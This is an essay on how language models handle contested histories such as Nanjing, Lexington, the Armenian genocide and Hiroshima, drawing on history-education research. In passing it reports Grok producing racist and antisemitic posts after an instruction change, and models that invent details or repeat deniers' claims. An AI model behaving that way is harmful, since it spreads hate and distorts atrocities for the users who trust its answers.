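# How language models should handle contested historical narratives

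## What is a contested historical narrative, and what are flattening and false balance?

A contested historical narrative is an account of past events that other groups, states or scholars dispute, whether over facts, causes, blame or naming. Schoolbooks, museums and newspapers have long carried such accounts, and chatbots now do too. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write replies. People ask chatbots who started a war, whether a famine was genocide, or who invented the radio. A model can mishandle such a question by presenting one account as if no other existed, or by treating a discredited account as equal to a well-supported one.

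Suppose someone asks a chatbot what happened in Nanjing in 1937, when Japanese troops took the city, then China's capital. One bad answer would be: "The Japanese army massacred 300,000 people." Another would be: "Some people believe the Japanese army carried out a massacre, while others believe the story is Chinese propaganda. Both views have their supporters."

The first answer overstates how much historians from the two countries agree, and the second understates it. In 2006 China and Japan launched a joint study with ten historians from each side. Their report recorded agreement that the war of 1937 to 1945 was an act of Japanese aggression, according to AFP's *New study on Nanking fails to bridge Japan, China history divide*, but the two sides disagreed on the number of dead in Nanking. The Chinese historians put it above 300,000, relying on a 1947 war crimes tribunal, while the Japanese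 historians pointed to estimates of 20,000, 40,000 and up to 200,000. Merkel-Hess and Wasserstrom, in *A New Consensus on the Rape of Nanking*, thought that newspapers had focused too much on the death toll and missed the more important news that historians appointed by both governments had, for the first time, agreed that the Japanese army committed atrocities. They doubted that anyone would ever establish the exact number, since few people keep careful records of the murdered in such chaos, and bodies were burned or buried en masse. The Japanese government likewise accepts, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Issues regarding History*, that the killing of noncombatants "cannot be denied", and says the number of victims is hard to determine.

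The answer with the single figure is an example of flattening, which means reducing a dispute to one account, or to a bland summary that omits the rival accounts and their evidence. A flattened answer isn't necessarily false. The Chinese figure may be right, but a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that others count differently, or why. A bland summary is harder to catch. For example, a fact-checker could find no error in the sentence "The fall of Nanjing was a tragic event that remains a sensitive subject in East Asia."

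The "both views have their supporters" answer is an example of false balance, which means giving accounts equal standing when the evidence for them is plainly unequal. It presents a real disagreement over numbers as a disagreement over whether the atrocities took place, which competent historians do not dispute.

Sanitizing means mentioning an event while leaving out or softening its worst established facts, and it can accompany either failure. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on 500 disputed events, gives the examples of a genocide described as "population displacement during conflict" and a state-made famine described as "agricultural difficulties". A flattened answer about Nanjing is also sanitized if it mentions only heavy fighting and civilian hardship. The same is true of a falsely balanced answer if it says that China remembers a tragedy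 and Japan a military operation but never mentions murder or rape.

The boundaries of these categories are not sharp. Ortu and colleagues also count an answer as falsely balanced when the user asked for opposing viewpoints and the model gave them without concluding which account is correct. This standard seems too strict for a student preparing a classroom debate, but about right for someone who will take the reply as a summary of what historians think.

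### What people disagree about

"Disputed" can mean several things, and much bad writing about history, by people as well as by models, comes from running them together.

People may dispute whether an event happened. The research group Policy Genome asked six chatbots about claims from Russian propaganda, including the false claim that the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged (Euronews, 2026). People may also agree that an event happened but dispute its scale, as Chinese and Japanese historians do with the Nanjing Massacre.

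Other disputes are about cause, and the parties to them may agree on nearly every date and document. Americans have argued about the causes of their Civil War since 1860, and the National Endowment for the Humanities' *All History Is Revisionist History* traces how interpretations have changed with American politics, law and, above all, attitudes to race. Disputes over blame add a moral or legal judgment to the question of cause. American Heritage's *Revising Twentieth Century* recounts how a group of American writers in the 1920s attacked the thesis of German guilt for the First World War. Blame is also disputed in the case of Nanjing. Shinichi Kitaoka, who headed the Japanese side of the joint study, said in an interview reproduced by China Digital Times that Japan was mostly responsible, "but not 100 per cent", and then mentioned the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek's order to fight.

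People also disagree about what to call an event. The Japanese foreign ministry writes of the "Nanjing Incident", where most English-language writers use "massacre". It also objects to the term "sex slaves" for the "comfort women", the women in the Japanese military's wartime brothels, and is itself a party to that dispute. People can disagree about a name even when they all accept that the deaths happened. Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, use "Cambodian Genocide" for all the deaths that the Khmer Rouge regime caused in the 1970s. They add that the tribunal in Cambodia found genocide only against the ethnic Vietnamese and the Cham, a Muslim minority. Most of the dead were ethnic Khmer, and their deaths did not meet the legal definition. One chatbot may therefore answer "yes, it was genocide" and another "mostly not, in law" without disagreeing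 about who died.

Finally, people dispute how to remember an event. Virginia removed Richmond's statue of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee in September 2021. Two people could agree on every fact of Lee's career and still disagree about whether to remove the statue.

The distinctions matter because these questions need different kinds of answer. Graves, photographs and army records can help establish whether a massacre happened and how large it was, but they are less direct evidence of who was to blame, and no document can settle which statues a city should put up. The same event can also be beyond reasonable doubt in one respect and open in another, as Nanjing is. People who want to cast doubt on an atrocity often exploit this by moving from real uncertainty about the number of victims to the suggestion that the crime itself is uncertain. A model that describes the whole subject as "controversial"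 unintentionally suggests the same thing.

### Revision and denial

Historians often revise their accounts, and they regard this as a normal part of their work. James McPherson, as president of the American Historical Association, called revision "the lifeblood of historical scholarship" in an essay for the association. An essay from the National Endowment for the Humanities describes three ways revision happens. One is the discovery of new evidence. In the 1960s, archaeologists found the site at L'Anse aux Meadows in Newfoundland, which strongly supported the view that Norse settlers had reached the Americas about a thousand years ago, well before Columbus. Another is the use of new methods on old material. Genetic evidence from living descendants firmly established that Thomas Jefferson had fathered children with Sally Hemings, whom he enslaved. Most often, historians' perspective shifts,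 as when they began to study women and laboring people whom earlier accounts had left out.

The Jefferson case is a reason not to assume that the accepted account is the true one. The Hemings family had handed down the story for generations, and historians had mostly ignored it. Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that consensus can shift as evidence emerges, and they ask readers to treat the reference accounts in their test as an approximation of current scholarship.

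Denial, by contrast, means rejecting or distorting established facts for a political or ideological purpose. In a 1991 resolution, quoted in the American Historical Association's *AHA Failures on Holocaust Denial*, the association's governing council stated that "No serious historian questions that the Holocaust took place." *The Working Definition of Holocaust Denial and Distortion*, from the intergovernmental International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), lists separately from outright rejection any efforts to excuse or minimize the Holocaust and gross understatement of the number of victims. IHRA's *Understanding Holocaust Distortion* (2023) describes an example that contains no false date or figure, in which someone argues that the Holocaust has no place in their own nation's history because it was a Nazi German crime, and leaves out the local people who took part.

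Differences in vocabulary make chatbots harder to judge. Historians use "revisionist" as a neutral word for what they all do, while Ortu and colleagues, like many computer scientists, use "revisionism" for altering facts to serve an agenda, which historians would call denial or distortion. A high "revisionism score" in such research is therefore a bad result, and it doesn't measure whether a model reflects new scholarship.

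The other difficulty is that the definition of denial depends on why someone rejects the facts, and a language model can repeat a denier's claim without any political aim. *The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) calls this "routine Holocaust distortion", a term used by Mykola Makhortykh, a media scholar at the University of Bern, and his colleague Elizaveta Kuznetsova. It means a misrepresentation that nobody asked for and that arises from the way the technology works, such as models' tendency to invent details. Any political purpose belonged to whoever wrote the text the model learned from. So it makes more sense to ask whether an answer repeats a denier's claims than whether the model is a denier.

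### How a language model comes to answer

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Given "Japanese troops entered Nanjing in December", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next word gets a slightly higher probability. Over a huge number of these steps, the model learns grammar, facts, and whatever accounts of the past the text contains.

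The model therefore learns what people tend to write, which is not always what the evidence supports. A claim repeated on thousands of web pages will influence it more than a finding in one archive-based monograph. The available text is also unevenly divided among languages. Ulloa and colleagues cite an estimate that English makes up about 20 percent of web content and Khmer, the language of Cambodia, 0.12 percent. Companies do not publish exactly what they train on, so these figures are only a rough guide to each language's share of the training data.

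Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how a model answers. Typically, people or other models compare several answers to one question, and the training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. This stage largely determines a model's tone, how much it hedges, and which requests it refuses. Ulloa and colleagues point out that without such training, a model's replies about atrocities would largely follow the statistics of its training text. Post-training can therefore correct what pretraining got wrong, but it also gives the few organizations that build these models a good deal of influence. Ortu and colleagues warn that these organizations could, in principle, use it to favor the narratives they prefer.

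The company that deploys a model then adds system instructions, which the model receives before the user's question and the user usually does not see. The company might use them to set a persona, forbid some topics or ask for neutrality on politics. It can rewrite them in minutes without retraining the model, and the effects can be large. For example, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*).

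Many chatbots can also search the web, and their replies then draw on the pages they find as well as on what the model learned in training. Search helps with recent scholarship, but using the results still takes judgment. Ortu and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on chatbots and the war in Ukraine, describe models that took a false claim from a reputable page and missed that the page was debunking it.

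A bad answer about Nanjing could have several causes. Most of the text the model learned from may have given one side's account, or the people rating its answers may have preferred a tidy one. The model may also have been following an instruction to avoid controversies, or using a nationalist website it found in a search. The user sees only the reply and usually cannot tell which of these caused the problem.

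### Why a chatbot is not a textbook

Encyclopedias and textbooks also flatten contested histories. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of Wikipedia's language editions, describes how a Romanian article may present an event as a heroic defense of independence, while the Turkish or Russian article presents it as a failed rebellion or a justified annexation. All the editions have a neutrality policy, but their editors often rely on their own national historians, and the sources they cite rarely overlap.

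Still, the whole dispute is public. Anyone can compare the two articles, follow the footnotes, and look up what an article said in 2005. A textbook has named authors and a publisher, and teachers, parents and rival historians can read the same page and complain about it.

A chatbot's answer is private. Ulloa and colleagues note that a newspaper or broadcast gives everyone the same content, whereas a model is unlikely to give the same reply twice and can tailor its wording to what it has learned about the user. Two students in one class may get different accounts of the same famine and not find out unless they compare them. The reply also usually shows no author. Historians begin by asking who made a document, for whom and why, and these questions are hard to answer for a chatbot's reply. The reply may contain links, but Makhortykh observes that the user has no need to open them because the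 information is already in the reply.

This flexibility also helps users, because a chatbot, unlike a textbook, will at least try to answer if they ask what Japanese historians make of the Chinese figure or which tribunal it came from. But users are unlikely to ask unless they know the figure is disputed, and a flattened answer leaves out the dispute.

Shu and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read short, factually accurate summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some read text from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which the researchers had told either to write as a historian and teacher (the default) or to take a liberal or conservative slant. The readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely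 conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries, 3.67 after its liberal ones and 3.36 after its conservative ones.

A tenth of a point is a small effect. When the researchers split the readers by their own politics, the effect of the default summaries no longer differed detectably from that of Wikipedia in any group. The experiment also covered only two events and one model, and measured opinions straight after reading. Still, it shows that two accurate summaries of the same event can leave readers with different views, so checking a model's facts one by one will not catch everything that matters.

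Small effects matter more when many people are exposed to them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (The Star, 2026) reports that nearly half of American teenagers have used a chatbot for research. These figures cover all subjects, not just history. Makhortykh reports that 18.6 percent of American respondents and 12.7 percent of German ones had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust, in a 2025 survey of about 1,000 people in each country.

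## How do historians weigh accounts that conflict?

Historians regularly deal with conflicting accounts but have written little about how they choose among them. In *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), the educational psychologist Sam Wineburg called them "tight-lipped" on the subject. To study their reasoning, he gave eight historians and eight high school seniors the same eight documents about a single morning and asked them to say what they were thinking as they read.

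On the morning of April 19, 1775, British troops marching from Boston to seize military stores at Concord, Massachusetts, came upon the local militia on the green at Lexington. Someone fired, the British killed eight colonists, and the American Revolutionary War began. Each side said the other had fired first. Cowgill and Waring (2017), who later repeated part of the study, reprint the documents in *Historical Thinking*. The documents differ on the first shot as follows.

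| Document | Date | Who fired first |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Warren's letter to the people of Britain, for the Massachusetts Provincial Congress | April 1775 | The British |
| Sworn statement of 34 militiamen | April 25, 1775 | The British, "to our knowledge" |
| Diary of Lieutenant John Barker, a British officer | Entry for April 19, 1775 | The colonists, with "one or two shots" |
| *London Gazette* report, from British commanders' letters | June 1775 | The colonists, from behind a wall and from buildings |
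| Diary of Ezra Stiles, president of Yale | August 1775 | Uncertain: the British Major Pitcairn blamed the colonists but did not see the first shot |
| Narrative by Ensign Jeremy Lister, a British officer | 1782 | The colonists |
| *April Morning*, a novel by Howard Fast | 1961 | Someone out of sight, then a British soldier |
| High school textbook by Samuel Steinberg | 1963 | Not stated, but only the British shoot |

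Four of the historians specialized in American history and four in other fields, such as Japanese or medieval history. The students had taken four years of history and had an average grade of 3.5 out of 4.

After the reading, the historians and students ranked the documents by trustworthiness. In an essay for the American Historical Association (1992), Wineburg reported an average correlation of .65 among the historians' rankings and .14 among the students', where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. All eight historians put Barker's diary first or second, and no student did. The historians put the textbook last, below the novel. Three students put it at or near the top, including a straight-A student Wineburg calls Darrel, who ranked it first.

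### What readers noticed in the textbook

Steinberg's passage is only a few sentences long. A handful of "embattled farmers" bar the way, the "rebels" stand their ground, the English fire a volley that kills eight patriots, and Paul Revere spreads the news of "this new atrocity".

The historians noticed how the wording took sides. The medievalist joked that the colonists "ride fast horses, and they stand their ground!" and pointed out that Steinberg had put "rebels" in quotation marks. Historians also remarked that Steinberg first calls the men farmers, then "rebels" in quotation marks, and finally patriots without quotation marks. Wineburg adds that Steinberg never says who fired first, but puts "They stood their ground" right before the English volley, so that readers supply the answer themselves.

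Darrel thought that Steinberg was "just reporting the facts", and another student called the passage "straight information". No student commented on the quotation marks, and few saw that "atrocity" was a loaded word. The students were competent readers. Darrel, for example, summarized each paragraph and turned back when he stopped following the text, as reading teachers ask. Cowgill and Waring found a similar gap 26 years later, when all seven of their teachers commented on the textbook's quotation marks and italics and none of their six students did.

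The historians also objected that the passage was wrong. Wineburg writes that neither side's witnesses describe the militia as standing their ground. That claim is slightly too strong, since Lister remembered the men as unwilling to disperse when Pitcairn ordered them to. But Lister also wrote that the men then fired and ran for a wall, and the militiamen swore that they were already dispersing when the British opened fire.

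Wineburg thinks students trust textbooks partly because of their style. He cites the discourse analyst Avon Crismore, who found that historians writing for adults often use words such as "may", "perhaps" and "suggests", but that most textbook authors leave them out. Students who have read only textbooks have therefore rarely seen a historian express uncertainty.

### Sourcing

Sourcing means asking who made a document, when, for whom and why, before relying on what it says. In Wineburg's study, historians looked at the attribution before reading the text 98 percent of the time, while students did so 31 percent of the time. Otherwise, the students read the page from top to bottom and treated the author's name at the end as one more fact.

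Skipping this step can lead to obvious mistakes. One of Cowgill and Waring's students thought Lister was a colonist until he reached the credit line, then admitted he should have read it first. When he read the excerpt from Fast's novel, he also wondered how the narrator's father could have died in the Revolution if the text was from 1961.

Sourcing shows that some of the Lexington documents deserve more trust than others. Six days after the fight, 34 militiamen swore to a single statement, and the Provincial Congress collected such statements to send to London. One of Cowgill and Waring's teachers remarked that six days was long enough for the men to agree on a story. Barker was just as partisan, but he admitted that after the shooting his men "were so wild they could hear no orders." The historians probably trusted him because he recorded something that reflected badly on his own side.

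Lister wrote his account seven years after the event. The Stiles diary gives Pitcairn's version indirectly. Pitcairn had told the story to a Mr. Brown, and Stiles, the president of Yale, heard it from a Governor Sessions. The diary still looks impressive because Stiles was on the opposing side and recorded Pitcairn's own version. Five of Cowgill and Waring's 13 participants questioned this chain, so people without training in history can judge a source well once they notice something in the text.

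### Contextualization

Contextualization means placing a document or event in the circumstances of its time and place. Warren's letter is a good test of this. He wrote that the government was punishing Massachusetts for refusing "a submission to slavery", and in the next sentences he professed loyalty to the king. Darrel, who knew the Declaration of Independence well, found this hypocritical. He assumed that the colonists had wanted independence all along and were hiding it.

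The medievalist knew much less about the Revolution, but saw that Warren was separating the king from his ministers so that the colonists could condemn the ministers and remain loyal subjects. A specialist in Native American history read the phrase "sister colonies" as an appeal for unity to the other colonies, although Warren had addressed the letter to Britain. Darrel's knowledge of what happened in 1776 hindered him, because he read Warren as if Warren knew it too.

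Context helps explain why each side blamed the other, though it can't show who fired first. Warren was asking British readers for sympathy, and would have lost it by admitting that the militia shot first. The British officers had to explain the deaths of eight of the king's subjects.

Historians can get context wrong too. Two of them, one in a trial run of the study, took Stiles's word "peasants" as a sign of snobbery. Wineburg points out that in 1775 the word could be an insult or could simply mean people who worked the land, and that you can't tell from a dictionary which Stiles meant.

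DiCostanzo et al. note that there are few recent studies of contextualization, and it is hard even to agree on what counts as contextualization. Six of Cowgill and Waring's participants realized that by "slavery" Warren meant British rule, not the enslavement of African Americans. Cowgill and Waring did not count this because it had no bearing on what happened on Lexington Green. That seems a mistake, since working out what a word meant in 1775 is a clear case of contextualization. Excluding it makes their participants look weaker at this skill than they were.

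### Corroboration and the first shot

Corroboration means comparing documents to see where they agree, conflict or leave something out. One of the specialists in American history in Wineburg's study paused at Lister's remark that the militia stood "in regular order", because he remembered another description of their formation. He flipped back, found it in Fast's novel, and said, "Oh, that's from Fast! Forget it!" One of the students had also distrusted the novel when he first read it, but by the last document he had forgotten his doubts, and details from the novel had become part of his picture of the battle.

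Wineburg then asked everyone which of three pictures showed the battle most accurately. A historian of Asia and one of the students chose the same picture, in which the colonists stand on a hill. The historian added that none of the documents mentioned a hill. The student decided there must have been a hill and used it to explain the militia's tactics.

Historians can establish much of what happened at Lexington by comparing accounts. Writers on opposing sides had reason to disagree but reported similar casualties. Warren wrote that the troops killed eight, and Lister put the killed and wounded together at seven or eight. Barker wrote that the British soldiers fired "without any orders", and Stiles heard that Pitcairn tried to stop them but couldn't. These accounts are more credible because British officers had little reason to invent a loss of discipline.

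Three British accounts blame the colonists for the first shot, but they aren't independent, since Barker and Lister served on the same expedition and the *Gazette* relied on its commanders' letters. Likewise, 34 signatures on one statement don't amount to 34 separate testimonies. The British accounts also disagree about where the shots came from. Barker said the militia fired as the troops approached, while Pitcairn and the *Gazette* placed at least some of the shooters behind a wall. Several of the British sources mention a wounded soldier and hits on Pitcairn's horse, which suggests that some colonist fired at some point. That doesn't contradict the militiamen, who never denied firing back and swore only that nobody "in our company" had fired first, "to our knowledge".

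That wording leaves room for a shot by someone outside the company, perhaps from behind the wall. A stray shot would fit much of the evidence, and it is roughly what happens in Fast's novel, but that doesn't make it true. Wineburg chose documents that gave no right answer, and none of Cowgill and Waring's participants reached a firm conclusion about who fired first. A careful reader can therefore say with some confidence that British troops killed about eight colonists in uncontrolled fire, but not who fired first.

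### Can people learn to do this?

Avishag Reisman's *Reading Like a Historian* (2012) reports the first extended trial of teaching these skills in an urban school district. The six-month trial involved 236 eleventh-grade students in five San Francisco high schools. Some classes replaced ordinary textbook teaching with lessons in which students used background knowledge to question conflicting documents and then tried to reconcile them. These students did significantly better than the others on all four measures: historical thinking, the ability to apply it to present-day issues, factual knowledge, and general reading comprehension.

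The result on factual knowledge matters most for teachers, who often worry that time spent on documents will leave students knowing less history. In this quasi-experiment, Reisman did not assign students to the two kinds of class at random, so differences between the classes or their teachers could account for some of the gains. Historical reading skills are also hard to measure. In *The Difficulty of Assessing Disciplinary Historical Reading*, Reisman cites research finding that students' reasoning behind correct answers on a New York state exam did not match the historical analysis the exam was supposed to test.

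Cowgill and Waring's results are less encouraging. Their six students had all passed the national Advanced Placement exam in American history, which requires essays based on documents, yet none looked at a document's source before reading it. The seven teachers did so only three times between them. Both groups often compared documents, but the teachers were better at going back to a source afterward and revising their opinion of it.

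The study was very small, included no historians, and used unreliable statistics. For instance, Cowgill and Waring report a t value of 0.463 as statistically significant, although a sample of that size needs a value of about 2.2. The recorded remarks are more useful than the statistical tests.

Ten students from a high school that teaches historical thinking in all its history courses have also repeated the Lexington task. They sourced, contextualized and corroborated more often than the students of 1991, even though their academic ability varied more. But they tended to label each document reliable or unreliable, and they compared documents in pairs without considering all eight together. They seem to have learned the procedure without the ideas about history that make it useful.

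### Three beliefs about historical knowledge

According to *Podcasts as Teacher Talk in Historical Thinking* (2024), the education researchers Liliana Maggioni, Patricia Alexander and Bruce VanSledright identified three stances that people take toward claims about the past. In the "copier" stance, an account is a copy of what happened, either right or wrong, and one authority has the correct version. In the "subjectivist" stance, authorities can disagree, but only as a matter of opinion. In the "criterialist" stance, people construct accounts of the past, and these can be judged by shared standards.

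*Epistemic cognition in history education* (2022) traces this framework to the CHATA research project and to a general theory of knowledge by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn and colleagues. It calls one stance "borrower", meaning someone who picks and chooses among accounts. Maggioni, VanSledright and Alexander developed a questionnaire to measure such beliefs and gave it to elementary school teachers and college history professors (*Walking on the Borders*, 2009).

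The first belief, that an account is a copy of the past, leads to flattening. If it were true, two conflicting accounts couldn't both be right, and it would make sense to find the authority who has the correct one and ignore the rest. Wineburg's students rarely compared accounts, but searched for the right answer and became flustered when the documents contradicted one another. Someone who thinks this way might sum up Lexington as "The British fired first and killed eight men" and see no reason to mention Barker.

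The second belief, that accounts are only opinions, leads to false balance. It leaves nobody with grounds for preferring Barker's diary to Fast's novel, and the summary becomes "Americans blame the British, the British blame the Americans, and it depends on your point of view." This does little harm on the question of who fired the first shot, where the witnesses do conflict, but a great deal on the question of whether Japanese troops committed atrocities in Nanjing.

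The third belief avoids both mistakes, because a reader who holds it can leave open who fired the first shot and still explain why the diary is better evidence than the textbook. This link between beliefs and mistakes rests more on reasoning than on measurement, and it applies to chatbots only by analogy. A language model's answers can have the same faults even if the model believes nothing about history.

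People can also combine the first two beliefs. In *So What are Your Epistemic Beliefs About History Anyway?*, VanSledright describes watching teachers deal with conflicting accounts. Some changed the subject. Others divided history into real facts, which they taught, and opinions, which they dismissed as biased. He notes that they seldom explained how to tell the two apart. The division also leaves students with no way to judge an argument about causes or blame, since it treats every such argument as an opinion.

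### Criticisms of the research

The historians did better than the students even though not all of them knew more about the Revolution. On a quiz of names and events from an American textbook, the four historians who worked in other fields averaged 35 percent, and two of the students scored higher than one of the historians.

Wineburg's *Reading Abraham Lincoln* (1998) compares two historians as they read seven documents on Lincoln's views about race. One had spent his career on Lincoln and the Civil War, and the other was an American historian with a different specialty. Comments that put the documents in context made up 61 percent of the specialist's remarks and 31 percent of the other historian's. The second historian soon became confused, but he kept asking questions and admitting what he did not know, and by the end he had reached the point where the specialist began. General skill can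 therefore partly make up for missing knowledge, but it takes work.

The small samples are harder to defend. Wineburg's eight historians all came from universities around San Francisco, and they read about one event from the history of the country they worked in. Thinking aloud in front of a researcher may also have made them more careful than usual. Marino (2022), in *Rethinking Historical Thinking*, lists three later studies that reused the Lexington task. Because their participants were teachers, student teachers and high school students, these studies can't confirm that historians read as Wineburg described, though they can confirm that students struggle.

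Marino says that historians rarely reject a source for being inaccurate. His main objection to asking people to rank documents by trustworthiness is that it suggests historians sort evidence into good and bad and throw away the bad. To show how historians use inaccurate sources, he gave ten flawed sources on Passchendaele, a First World War battle, to two leading experts on the war, 14 doctoral students in other fields of history, and 14 able high school students. He asked them what was wrong with each source and how they would use it.

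One source was the memoir of David Lloyd George, the wartime prime minister, who blamed the battle on his commander, Douglas Haig, and claimed to have been powerless to stop it. The high school students generally saw that such sources were self-serving, but most still proposed to use the memoir only to report Lloyd George's opinions. The doctoral students, like the experts, saw that it was poor evidence about the battle but good evidence of how politicians in the 1930s wanted people to remember it. They likewise used an optimistic army dispatch to show what the government had told the public.

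The criticism is fair when applied to classrooms where sourcing has become a routine of finding the author, declaring the author biased and moving on. Every author at Lexington had a bias, so a student who applied this rule consistently would have no evidence left. The criticism is less fair to the historians in Wineburg's study, who ranked a partisan officer's diary highest and learned a good deal from Warren's letter by treating it as propaganda. Ranking the documents was also only the last task Wineburg gave them.

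Marino's study adds 16 trained readers and a different event, which partly addresses the concern about small samples. Marino's students, however, never compared sources with one another, while Cowgill and Waring's did so readily. Marino suggests that students may corroborate when a task presents documents side by side but do not think to do so when deciding how to use a single source.

These skills may also depend on working with familiar kinds of sources. MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do* describes tests in which historians judged unfamiliar websites. Many relied on superficial features such as fonts and footnotes. Several concluded that the American College of Pediatricians was more reputable than the American Academy of Pediatrics, from which it had split in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. One explanation is that historians are used to scholarly publishing,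 where editors and reviewers provide some check on footnotes.

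## Which historical questions should be presented as open and which as settled?

The documents on Lexington show roughly how many colonists died but not who fired first. Anyone who writes about the past for the public has to separate settled questions from open ones, and people often disagree about which are which. Philosophers of education have argued over this for half a century, because teachers must decide when to lead a class to the right answer and when to present the arguments and let pupils make up their own minds. Most of the philosophers' examples are moral or political, so not all of their tests for whether a question is open suit history.

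### Four tests

In 1971 Charles Bailey proposed that a matter is controversial if a number of people in fact disagree about it. This test is easy to apply but too broad. Bertucio points out in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (2016) that it would let classes debate whether the Holocaust happened, simply because deniers exist. Bertucio cites a 2014 assignment that had eighth graders in California examine whether the Holocaust happened or was propaganda for political and financial gain. The British teachers' magazine Tes criticizes William Latson, an American school principal, for staying neutral on the Holocaust on the grounds that not everyone believes it happened.

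Robert Dearden offered a stricter test in 1981, calling a matter controversial if "contrary views can be held on it without those views being contrary to ..." The philosopher Michael Hand became the test's best-known defender with a 2008 article. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, explains how teachers should apply the test. They should teach a claim as true if it is known to be true, and try to rid pupils of the belief if it is known to be false. If neither is known but the claim has enough support to be a serious possibility, they should explain it without trying to persuade anyone.

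Hand's main objection to Bailey's test is that a teacher who stays neutral wherever people disagree gives pupils the impression that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief." Tillson finds Hand's two main arguments defective, but he keeps Hand's own test for what he calls "momentous" propositions, where a false belief does serious harm. The claim that a genocide happened seems to be one of these.

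People can still examine a question that is treated as settled. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand argues that pupils can usefully investigate established historical facts for themselves, provided the answer is hard to find and they don't yet know it. A chatbot can likewise show why historians accept an answer and invite the user to check the evidence, without pretending that the answer is in doubt.

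Another test is based on public values, meaning a state's commitment to basic rights and liberties. Under this test, a moral question is controversial if those values neither commend nor condemn either side. According to Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a guide to one of Hand's earlier papers, Hand rejects this test because it confuses teaching with coercion. For example, the state shouldn't force anyone to eat vegetables, but schools may still encourage healthy eating.

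In *Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who study how American teachers handle politics, treat an issue as open if it has "traction in the public sphere", for instance on ballots, in courts or in party platforms. They want to prepare students for the debates they will meet as citizens, some of which involve poor arguments. But they make an exception for matters of fact. Jordan (2021) reports in *Engaging controversy in the classroom* that they think teachers who present a settled empirical question as open ask students to take seriously evidence known to be false. On such questions, they would have teachers rely on experts.

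### The Armenian genocide

Starting in 1915, the Ottoman government deported the Armenians of Anatolia, and around a million of them died from massacres, forced marches and hunger. Turkey accepts that many Armenians died but denies that the Ottoman government meant to destroy them as a people, and so rejects the word "genocide". The International Association of Genocide Scholars affirmed in 1997 that the events were genocide.

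The dispute over the Armenian genocide reached American courts through a curriculum guide on genocide that Massachusetts published in 1999. After a local Turkish group complained about the draft, the state's education commissioner, David Driscoll, added references to what the group called the "contra-genocide perspective". He later removed them because, he said, the law behind the guide called for teaching about the genocide, not debating whether it had happened. Education Week (2010) reported that parents, students, teachers and a Turkish American association sued and lost. The appeals court treated the guide as part of the curriculum, which the state could revise even under political pressure, and made no finding about what happened in 1915.

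According to Abraham's *The Armenian Controversy in Massachusetts*, two of the plaintiffs, the history teacher Bill Schechter and his student Ted Griswold, argued that students should learn that many historians call the deaths a genocide and some disagree. That statement is accurate, but it omits how many historians disagree and how good their reasons are.

The most serious dissent comes from historians such as Guenter Lewy, who accepted in 2005 that an enormous number of Armenians died but argued that the evidence did not prove a central plan to exterminate them. Other historians have answered him with evidence. In July 1915 the German ambassador in Constantinople reported to Berlin that the Ottoman government was pursuing the extermination of the Armenians. Germany was the Ottomans' ally, so he had little reason to invent this. Ottoman courts tried some of the organizers after the war,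 and the Turkish-born historian Taner Akçam has since published work on the orders themselves. Few specialists now side with Lewy. By Hand's test the question is settled, although historians still disagree about how far ahead the Ottoman leaders planned the killing. Vahakn Dadrian thought they had intended it for a long time, while Donald Bloxham and Ronald Suny describe a policy that became murderous under the pressures of war.

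Under Bailey's test, the Armenian genocide is an open question as long as the Turkish government objects, so any state could reopen the history of its own crimes by denying them. The political test has a similar weakness, since the Massachusetts lawsuit would count as evidence that the matter was open. Hess and McAvoy avoid this problem by making an exception for empirical questions, but that exception relies on something very like Hand's test. Public values don't help, because people who condemn genocide out of a commitment to human rights can still disagree about whether one took place.

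### Hiroshima

By contrast, the people who know the evidence best are divided over the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Richard Frank argued in *Downfall* (1999) that intercepted Japanese messages show that Japan's leaders were unwilling to surrender on terms the Allies could accept, and that the bomb ended the war sooner than the alternatives would have. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gave more weight to the Soviet Union's entry into the war against Japan. Gar Alperovitz has argued since the 1960s that American leaders knew they could probably end the war without the bomb, and used it partly to impress the Soviets.

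The timing of events helps explain why the archives haven't settled this argument. Soviet troops attacked on August 9, three days after Hiroshima, and the United States bombed Nagasaki the same day. That night the emperor backed surrender. The effects of three shocks in four days are hard to separate, and nobody can observe what Japan would have done without one of them. Hand's test therefore leaves open whether the bomb was necessary, but some related facts are settled. President Truman told Americans that Hiroshima was "a military base". Although the city did house an army headquarters, most of the dead were civilians.

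The question also counts as open under Bailey's test, though for a poor reason. A 2015 Pew survey found that 56 percent of Americans and 14 percent of Japanese thought the bombing justified, while 79 percent of Japanese thought it was not. Judged by opinion within each country, the question is much closer to settled in Japan than in the United States, although historians in both countries can read the same documents. Political traction also changes over time. The issue had plenty in 1994, when the US Senate condemned the Smithsonian's planned exhibition of the *Enola Gay*, the plane that dropped the bomb, as "revisionist and offensive". It has much less now, but historians are no closer to agreement.

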